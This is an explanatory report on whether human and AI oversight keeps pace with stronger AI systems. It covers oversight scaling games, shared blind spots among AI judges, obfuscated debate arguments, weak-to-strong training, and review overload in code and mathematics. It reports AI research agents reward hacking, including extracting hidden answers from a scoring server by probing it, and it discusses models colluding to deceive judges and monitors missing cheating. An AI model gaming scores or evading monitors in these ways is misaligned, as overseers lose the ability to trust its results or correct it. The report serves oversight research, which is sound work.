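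| List of points to research | Time, and an open mind | None (Recchia and colleagues) | Research makes people surer of wrong answers |
| Warden | A second model that can read the conversation | Successful manipulation fell by 35 (Wachowiak and colleagues) | False alarms put people off good advice |

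## Testing whether AI help keeps up with stronger systems

The company's test of a reviewing tool shows how well the tool works with the current agent. Claim 3 is that when the developer releases a stronger agent, buying a stronger tool may not keep reviews as reliable. The tool may improve more slowly than the agent or make the same mistakes as the agent, and the agent's arguments may grow too long for anyone to check.

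### How fast the help has to improve

The capability gap is how much stronger a system is than its supervisor. To estimate what a gap does to oversight, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game in which a weaker overseer tries to stop a stronger system from getting something past it. They gave both sides Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If the overseer's rating in the game is E_O and the system's is E_S, then

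$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_S - E_O)/400}}$$

With equal ratings the overseer wins half the time. An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

A model's rating in the game depends on its general ability, for which Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena. They assume this relationship has three stages. Below a certain ability, a model can't play at all, so a little more ability doesn't help. Above that level, its game rating rises in a straight line. The rating levels off once the model plays as well as possible, which happens at a low level of ability in noughts and crosses. They found this pattern in a simple counting game, where players take turns adding one to four to a running count and the first to say 21 wins.

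The slopes of the two lines matter more than the gap. Suppose an overseer and a system are evenly matched in the game today, and both then gain 400 points of general ability. If the system gains one game point for each general point and the overseer gains half a point, the overseer falls 200 points behind and wins 24% of the time. If the slopes are swapped, the overseer wins 76% of the time, even though the gap in general ability is the same. A company can therefore upgrade its tool every time it upgrades its agent and still fall behind. Engineers' own skill doesn't improve with each software release, so their line is nearly flat.

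Engels and colleagues had language models play both sides of four oversight games and estimated how often oversight would succeed when the overseen system was rated 400 general Elo points above its overseer.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group find the one member who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
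| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

At this gap, the judge in Debate does barely better than picking a side at random, which would be right half the time. Debate looks much better than the other games because a random player almost never wins those.

These estimates already include the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so extra steps help only if the overseer has a large enough advantage at each. The advantage is how much higher an overseer rates than a system of equal general ability. In this invented example, the gap is 400 points and all models gain one point of game rating for each point of general ability.

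| Steps | Success with no advantage | Success with a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9% | 50% |
| Two | 6% | 58% |
| Four | 2% | 52% |

The backdoor game is closest to the company's own problem. Stronger attackers won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the overseer. Even the strongest attackers didn't win much more than 50% of games against the weakest overseers, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate, based on the fitted lines, that oversight succeeds 10% of the time. The backdoors were also simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people, and Engels and colleagues prompted the models to behave badly.

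If the company keeps old versions of the agent and the tool, it can measure how its own false acceptance rate changes across generations. It could pair three generations of the agent with three generations of the tool and record the rate for each of the nine pairings. At 114 wrong outputs per pairing, this takes 1,026 wrong outputs. If false acceptance rises from one generation to the next even when the tool and agent are upgraded together, the tool is not keeping up with the agent.

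### Whether stronger systems talk their judges round

A stronger system may also be more persuasive, and the debate game gives some evidence about this. On three of the four sets of questions, the debaters' ratings stayed about the same as their general ability rose, while the judges' ratings improved. On the fourth, both were mostly flat. Engels and colleagues read this as a sign that a good judge could remain effective against extremely persuasive systems. This is probably because both debaters become more persuasive together, so neither gains an advantage over the judge. This would be particularly useful for human judges, whose accuracy would hold steady as the debaters improved.

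Debate requires the debaters to really oppose each other. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true. Their judges were also language models, and their questions didn't get harder as the debaters improved, whereas the company's questions will.

None of this applies to a reviewing tool that only gives a verdict, because, like the single advisers in Khan and colleagues' study, it has no opponent to cancel out its persuasiveness. To test whether a stronger tool is harder to resist, the company can give the same engineers the same kind of question with a weaker and then a stronger tool, and occasionally instruct each tool to argue for a wrong verdict. If engineers accept more of those verdicts from the stronger tool, its persuasiveness is growing faster than their ability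 to resist it.

### Errors that the helpers share

The company might buy several reviewing tools in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose three AI judges each miss 10% of wrong answers. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of wrong answers, or 1 in 1,000. But if they share a blind spot, so that the same wrong answers account for six of each judge's ten percentage points, all three will miss about 6%, or 60 in 1,000. Adding a fourth judge with the same blind spot would make almost no difference. Each judge misses 10% in both cases, so the company can't find the problem by testing them one at a time.

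Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. They started from an existing measure that compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

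Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of questions by chance, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. A similarity score of 0 means two models agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. In the example above, any two of the judges with a common blind spot agree on about 92% of the wrong answers they review, which gives a score of 0.57. Goel and colleagues' version, called CAPA, also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how much probability it gave to each option.

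The researchers then had nine models judge answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged that a much smaller Qwen model had answered 71% of the questions correctly. It gave a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model got 51% right on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model got 41%. The preference remained for all nine judges after the researchers controlled for accuracy, though it was weaker in the larger ones. Using a reviewing model from a different company doesn't fully solve this problem, because judges also favoured similar models from other families.

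The trend as models improve matters most for claim 3. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for chance. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. If the trend continues, the mistakes of the company's agent and its tools will overlap more with each generation, and a second opinion from AI will be less useful.

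The study used multiple-choice questions and openly available models, so it doesn't show how similar current coding agents' mistakes are. It also didn't establish that similarity causes favourable judgements, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

The company should therefore choose its second tool by how many faults both tools would miss. Suppose the first tool misses 10% of faults. If the second also misses 10%, and most of those are the same faults, about 6% go undetected. A second tool that misses 20%, but independently of the first, would leave only 2%. The company can measure this share by running both tools on the same set of known faults. The set should include faults the agent made as well as ones engineers planted, because tools may recognise human mistakes more easily.

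### Arguments too long to check

The tools in these tests gave an opinion on work that somebody could grade. For harder work, the hope behind debate is that two strong systems will break a long argument into steps and direct the judge to the one that matters, so that the judge has to understand only that step. For example, two systems' dispute over a large change to a program might narrow to which version of a library the company has installed, which a person can look up.

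In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate in 2020 with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers blocked some of them with new rules. One trick was to say something ambiguous and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. To counter it, the researchers let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know which part of the argument was now in dispute.

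"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" describes a weakness in AI debate and reports no remedy for it. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false but still can't point to the faulty step. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and the judge has time to check 20, the judge has a 2% chance of finding it.

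A debater can use this trick without knowing where the mistake is. The debater picks a supporting claim that would be true if the debater's answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then supports that claim with another of the same kind, and so on. After enough steps, either the debater is defending something true or the argument contains several false assumptions that are hard to find.

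Barnes and Christiano illustrate the difficulty with RSA-2048, a number several hundred digits long. A fast test shows that it can be divided into smaller factors, but not what they are. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could use that ability to find the factors, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge, who could learn that testing whether a number has smaller factors is much easier than finding them. They couldn't find a similar way to distinguish the physics arguments.

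The judge can't reject all long arguments, because honest ones can look the same as dishonest ones. Suppose an honest argument has 100 steps and the judge is 99% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the judge should be only 37% sure that every step is right. A dishonest critic can therefore claim that there is probably a mistake somewhere without finding one. In one honest argument that was less than half written out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single step to side with the honest debater.

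Writing out the whole argument for a checker to read doesn't solve the problem either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version with steps small enough for people to judge can be far too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if random checks would expose its flaws. For that, the argument must be fairly short or still hold if some of its steps are wrong.

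### A debate with probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) turns the second condition into a set of rules for debate. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each smaller claim a probability of being true, without having to find the flaw. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, and a person judges the final one.

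Suppose a dishonest prover divides a false claim into ten parts, one of which is wrong, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator gives each part a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably choose a true part, in which case the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover repeats this at the next level, the error is about one percentage point. The prover earns rewards only for finding errors in the probabilities, so it gains very little by hiding a flaw that it can't find either.

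Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can match any dishonest prover on average, using a limited amount of extra computation. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only if it can answer every smaller claim it uses and its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts can't change the conclusion much. Their example is the claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds do, the claim still holds even if nearly a sixth of all the studies turn out to be badly flawed. The 100-step argument isn't stable, because one wrong step invalidates it.

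When every argument for a true answer is unstable, the method rejects them all. The company would lose some useful work but wouldn't be misled. How much it would lose depends on how many important arguments are stable, which the proofs don't show. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think most conclusions people draw from many uncertain pieces of evidence will be stable.

The method may also require a lot of computation. The bound on the estimator's computation grows roughly eightfold with each extra part the prover divides a claim into, so the prover can use only a few parts at a time. The honest prover's guaranteed reward also shrinks with depth. With the degree of stability in the drug example and five levels of argument, it is 1/4,096 of a unit, which would be a faint signal in training. Three of the authors later found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The paper is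 purely mathematical and doesn't test the method on AI systems.

The company can still use the idea in code review by asking the agent for many tests that each support the conclusion separately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend this in their own example, where the estimator assigns low probabilities if the tests are thin. To check whether this helps, the company can give reviewers some programs it knows will fail, without telling them where the faults are. The reviewers pass if they withhold approval, even if they never find the fault.

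### Training without judging the hard work

Another approach is to stop trying to judge hard outputs. In weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, a weak model labels examples imperfectly and a stronger model trains on those labels. The strong model can become more accurate than its supervisor. The weak model stands in for people, and researchers hope that a system could learn what people mean from their imperfect judgements and apply it where people can't judge.

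Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The weak supervisors averaged 79.2% accuracy. The strong models averaged 82.5% after training on the weak supervisors' labels and 86.3% after training on correct ones, so by these averages they recovered about 46% of the gap between 79.2% and 86.3%.

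Burns and colleagues attributed the gain to weak labels bringing out knowledge that the strong model already has. Goel and colleagues found that the strong model also learns things from its supervisor that it didn't know. In cases where the supervisor was right and the model trained on correct labels was wrong, the model trained on weak labels was right 42% of the time. Gains were larger when the supervisor and the strong model were less alike, so this method may also become less useful if models' mistakes keep converging. People may make different mistakes from models, which would help, but these experiments used models as supervisors.

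Both accuracy figures in the formula come from questions with known answers, so the company couldn't calculate the share recovered for work that nobody can judge. It could test the method on easier work and assume that the result carries over, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that it can't measure this directly without judging the hard work. They see two possible solutions, which are either to understand model generalisation well enough to predict the result or to find a way to judge the hard work.

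### Automated research on oversight

In April 2026, the Anthropic study *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported an attempt to have AI agents improve weak-to-strong training. Wen was also the first author of the 2024 RLHF experiments. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The weak supervisor had half a billion parameters and the strong model four billion, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, with 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

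The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On a mathematics task, one found that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it didn't need the supervisor. On a coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted the hidden answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether their score went up. The researchers' patches led to new kinds of cheating. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

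Because the agents could submit without limit, they were in effect choosing methods by test score, so the 0.97 probably overestimates how well the best method works elsewhere. Trials on new tasks are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, still twice the human baseline. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse.

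Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within noise. They tried only one method, and they suspect that their simple way of reading the model's preferences was at fault. The result still gives Anthropic a reason to repeat any test of an oversight method on its production system.

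The researchers in the study spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. But the problem had a single numerical score, which Anthropic says makes it unusually suitable for automation. Anthropic also warns that agents' ideas may become harder to verify, and that the main difficulty in alignment research may shift from having ideas to evaluating them.

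### Failures that have benchmarks

An August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), tested whether automated research could improve models' behaviour more directly. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on training methods for a small model. Each method had about half an hour of training, and the agents saw only its scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers hid another benchmark from the agents to check whether the improvement was real.

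The top method outperformed the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they worked in almost every comparison in an open-ended audit where another AI invented new situations. The result didn't carry over when the agents trained against only one benchmark, so the variety of the tests mattered.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with experience in the field proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the top scorer of roughly 150. Picking the highest of many noisy scores makes a method look better than it is. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

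A second experiment resembles the company's future more closely, because the supervisor was weaker than the system it was correcting. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable by one general index (158 against 156). After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. But the capability gap was very small, and the agent had been optimising for the same audit that produced the 65%.

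The monitors found less cheating than in April. They flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly for rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported. But the monitors ran on the same model as the researchers, Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have had the same blind spots. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Developers also have AI systems read models' written reasoning for signs of cheating, but this helps only while that reasoning reveals what the model is doing.

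The reported methods may have damaged the models' general abilities in ways the automatic checks missed. The researchers rejected any method that clearly caused such damage, but their test was too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. The reported methods lowered the models' scores for following instructions on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but ten out of ten are hard to explain that way, even though some of the runs used the same starting model.

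### Adding up the evidence

Chen and colleagues chose problems where "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". They present this as an answer to Bowkis and colleagues, who are concerned about research that no benchmark can settle. People still had to inspect about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark and decide whether to trust it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that once agents also design the measurements, a flaw in one of them will spread to all the research that relies on it.

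They expect errors in AI-made research to be harder to spot than errors in human work, partly because training favours work that looks right. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for deceptive behaviour in a file called `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test to the model being tested. Agents can also produce so much research that reviewers hurry, and some arguments about very advanced systems may rely on concepts that people can't follow.

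Their other argument applies even if every paper is right. To decide whether the next model is safe, people have to combine many results, and those results often depend on the same assumptions. Suppose, for example, that there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. Ten papers each describe a test that a safe model always passes and a dangerous one passes a third of the time. The model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about one in 236,000.

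But suppose that all ten tests rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and a dangerous model would pass them all. Then the chance that the model is dangerous is still about 2.4%. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would not lower it. One test that didn't depend on the theory would reduce it to about 0.8%, even if a dangerous model had the same one-in-three chance of passing it.

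When agents do the research, such links become more common, since copies of one model share training data and ways of reasoning. Some links are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique, but others aren't. People could avoid much of the work of combining results by having an agent pick out the few most important papers, but then they would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods, including debate, don't handle this problem well. Prover-estimator debate helps somewhat, because the estimator can state how the truth of one claim depends on another. But each extra claim adds work, which limits the method to a few claims at a time, and a safety assessment may depend on hundreds of results.

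Optimists can point to the April and August results, in which people or benchmarks could check what agents had found, and to Carlsmith's view that much alignment research is ordinary experimental science. Anthropic suggests that if agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many fields, developers could use it to train agents to evaluate research that is harder to judge. Bowkis and colleagues would ask how anyone could tell whether this training had worked.

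Chen and colleagues concede that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much of the case for a model's safety will depend on such research.

Bowkis and colleagues propose two kinds of experiment. In the first, non-experts with AI help would try to answer research questions that people have answered since the models' training data ended, and researchers would check whether they reach the known answers. In the second, one team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. Repeating either experiment with each new generation of models would show whether the help was keeping up.

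## Reviewing when there is more output than people can read

The tests so far measured what the company's engineers notice when they review an output. The company also has to find out how much of the output they review, because its agent can write far more than they can read, even when none of it is difficult.

### How much of the code AI writes

By their own counts, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each use AI to write 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic's figure for May 2026 was over 80% of merged code, meaning code accepted into its shared codebase. These figures don't measure how carefully people reviewed the code, and a company could reach 80% with any amount of review.

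Anthropic's own models rated Claude as having "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. Leading means that the AI does most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises it, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't require the person to understand what they approve. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have lost track of their own work. These are anecdotes, and measuring how common the problem is would require records of who reviewed what.

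### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, obtained such records from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double, within twelve months, the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

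Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Because output was rising across the whole company, He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase to AI, about 1.46-fold in their main estimate. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. By the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

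The number of people reviewing code rose only 1.5 times, while the total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times. AI reviewers made up most of the difference.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| With an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The shares understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. People were still reviewing carefully. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

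He and his colleagues consider this company an unusually favourable place for AI tools, with no limit on spending and many new projects. Other companies' output may grow less, leaving them with less to review.

### What a flat revert rate can show

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, engineers did not make bug fixes more often than new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality, which seems right, since changes that broke the product at once would have led to more reverts.

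The merge rate is less informative. It fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat. But a lenient reviewer lets bad changes through along with good ones, so a steady merge rate is not evidence that the changes were sound.

The revert rate has a similar weakness, because people revert only the changes whose faults they notice. Suppose that 5% of changes are faulty and engineers notice and revert 40% of those, which gives a revert rate of 2%. If the fault rate doubles to 10% and engineers, who now read less of the code, notice and revert only 20% of the faulty changes, the revert rate is still 2%. He and colleagues also list defects, incidents and the difficulty of maintaining the code among the things their measures miss. Even if quality stayed the same, three times as many changes would bring three times as many faults.

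A long review of random samples, like the one in the search for missed failures, could settle more of this by comparing changes that people reviewed with changes that only an AI reviewed.

The pattern probably extends beyond one company. Bodkin and colleagues analysed leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that code output rose while human review comments per line fell. The rate was far lower still for automated "fleet" accounts. Comments per line are an indirect measure of review, since a reviewer can read closely and have nothing to add.

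### 722 mathematics manuscripts

Research papers are also accumulating faster than reviewers can read them. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that one author can now generate so many plausible manuscripts in a weekend that a conference subcommittee couldn't read them all in a round of reviewing. Reviewers used to treat polished prose as a sign of careful work, but authors can now produce it with AI in little time and with little effort.

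Mathematicians faced an extreme case in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents them as new results and gives rules for revising and citing them. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's paid service.

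By that measure, the 372 families took about 1,100 hours. If a specialist could check each manuscript in a 40-hour week, which would be quick for research mathematics, all 722 would take 28,880 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. Few specialists could read more than a handful, because the manuscripts range from number theory to theoretical computer science.

The number of attempts matters as well. Suppose, for illustration, that the model solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and failed on the other 3,700, and that only 2% of the failures produced a wrong proof that passed OpenAI's own screening. Then 74 of the 374 published results, about one in five, would be wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI, as a matter of open science, to publish the problems its model couldn't solve. That would also help readers judge how far to trust the published results.

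### What a machine-checked proof settles

Part of the collection doesn't depend on anyone reading the proofs, because they are written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository, reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, about 156 have a machine-checked proof and 216 don't. A company representative said about half of the results came out without full verification, which is slightly different, though the two figures may count different things.

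When Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file. A reader who trusts Lean can therefore skip the arguments, which are most of the reading, and read only the formal statements of what they prove. OpenAI had released a document with ten earlier results in August. It is 249 pages long, with a formal proof for every result, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

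Somebody still has to read the formal statements, because they may differ from what the mathematician meant, a risk Epoch AI raised about its open problems. For example, the proof checker Lean would accept a proof that every even number that is also odd is the sum of two primes, because no such number exists. Real mistakes of this kind are harder to see. A definition that is slightly too strict can leave a theorem with nothing to apply to, and Lean will still accept the proof.

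A formal proof may also not match the argument in the paper it accompanies. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the paper's argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a genuine solution, so the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. So a mathematician who studied the paper to learn why the result holds could have been studying an argument that no computer had checked.

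Lean also doesn't check who had an idea first. After the August release, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

### What mathematicians have found since

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after publishing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. A single mistake can therefore spread through papers that build on one another. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

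Accounts differ on who found the error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. The difference matters to anyone relying on the other manuscripts, because an effective internal audit would have checked all of them, while outside experts check the ones that interest them. Either way, three withdrawals in 722 give no estimate of the error rate, because they show only what people found in a day.

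Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects errors in some of the proofs, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the proofs without a Lean version. Readers disagree about the quality of the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. In Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse*, the mathematician Melissa Lee writes that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems, found it incomprehensible, and would have put it straight in the bin if he were a journal editor.

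Seven weeks later, nobody had finished checking even a prominent result in the collection, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which is one of the most famous open problems in geometry. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, found that the result simplified his own research but doubted that anyone understood the proof, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). The same page reports that an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, obtained with Claude, and that researchers verified it within about a week. If that is right, famous results can get checked quickly because everyone wants to know whether they are correct, while less famous ones wait.

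Length alone can also delay checking. OpenAI says its model has proved part of another famous problem, about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI is letting a committee of five physicists decide when to release it. They want to be convinced that it is correct first.

### Reviewers who lose the skill

It would be easier to find time to read the output if every engineer could review well, but people learn to recognise faults partly by writing code and repairing their own mistakes, and AI now does more of that work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make a system harder to oversee because the people in charge stop practising the work.

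Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this by randomly assigning developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI use didn't make the developers significantly faster on average, and that it impaired their conceptual understanding and their ability to read and debug code, which are skills a reviewer uses. The experiments covered people learning something new, so they don't show that experienced engineers lose what they already know.

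*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that AI help has repeatedly improved performance on the task at hand in controlled experiments, while later unaided ability stayed flat or fell. The size of these effects depends on how the help is designed. It also cautions that these results don't prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale, because company records measure existing skills much better than skills people are still acquiring.

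By contrast, 36.9% of the 331 Microsoft developers surveyed in Choudhuri (2026), *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, described taking on work that had been beyond them, with some learning new skills along the way. These are self-reports, and people who feel able to do new work may still be worse at finding faults in it. The survey also suggests that judgement matters more now because AI can supply a skill faster than it can reliably judge its own results.

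### Four ways to use scarce reading time

No company can read everything, so the remedies differ mainly in what they leave for people to do.

| Remedy | What people still do | Main cost | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Read the sample closely | Reading time, which grows quickly for rare faults | Faults in outputs outside the sample, and faults no reviewer recognises |
| Machine-checked proof | Read the formal statement | Writing a formal version | A wrong statement, and any quality that nobody can state formally |
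| AI reviewers | Check the complaints | Time spent on false complaints | Faults that the writer and the reviewer both miss |
| Comprehension audits | Explain their own work to outside experts | Experts who know the company's systems | Mistakes that the whole team believes |

#### Random sampling

Suppose a failure occurs once in 1,000 outputs. Let p be the rate of the failure and q the chance that a reviewer recognises it. The number of randomly chosen outputs they must read for a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance is

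$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - pq)}$$

If a failure occurs in 0.1% of outputs, reviewers who never miss it must read 2,995 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Reviewers who miss it half the time must read 5,990. At ten minutes per output, that is about 500 hours in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

| How often the failure occurs | Outputs to read if reviewers never miss it | If they miss half |
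|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 59,914 |

Reviewers who get worse at spotting failures have to read more outputs to find them. If their catch rate fell to a quarter, they would need to read four times as many outputs, about 12,000, to have the same chance of noticing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 outputs.

Sampling only partly solves the problem of volume. The sample size needed to rule out a given failure rate doesn't depend on how much the agent produces, but the reading still grows in step with the output unless the company accepts more faults. Suppose the company can accept ten faulty outputs a month. If the agent produces 10,000 outputs, the company needs to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, so its engineers read 2,995 of them. If the agent produces 100,000, the tolerable rate falls to 1 in 10,000 and they have to read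 29,956. Finding a failure in the sample also doesn't remove the other instances, which have already gone out to users.

#### Machine-checked proof

A proof covers every case, so it suits the parts of a program where a single failure would be serious and engineers can say exactly what must never happen. For example, they might ask for a proof that no customer can read another customer's messages. Someone then has to check that the formal rule covers every way of reading a message, including backups and administrators' tools. The method can't help with a summary or a research conclusion, because nobody can write a formal rule for either.

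#### AI reviewers

AI reviewers are the only remedy here that can keep up with the volume, and the company that He and colleagues studied was already relying on them. The best evidence about what they add comes from reviews of scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from Nature's family of journals. 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct, so the AI added information.

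Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person would. Three AI reviewers together covered 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel commented on, but only 46.3% of the panel's specific criticisms. AI reviewers may also miss the same faults as the system whose work they are reviewing.

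*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed authors and committee members at AAAI-26, a large AI conference where papers received AI reviews. Of those who responded, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful, and 49.4% thought the AI had overlooked points that a human reviewer would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that an AI review had changed their view of a paper.

#### Comprehension audits

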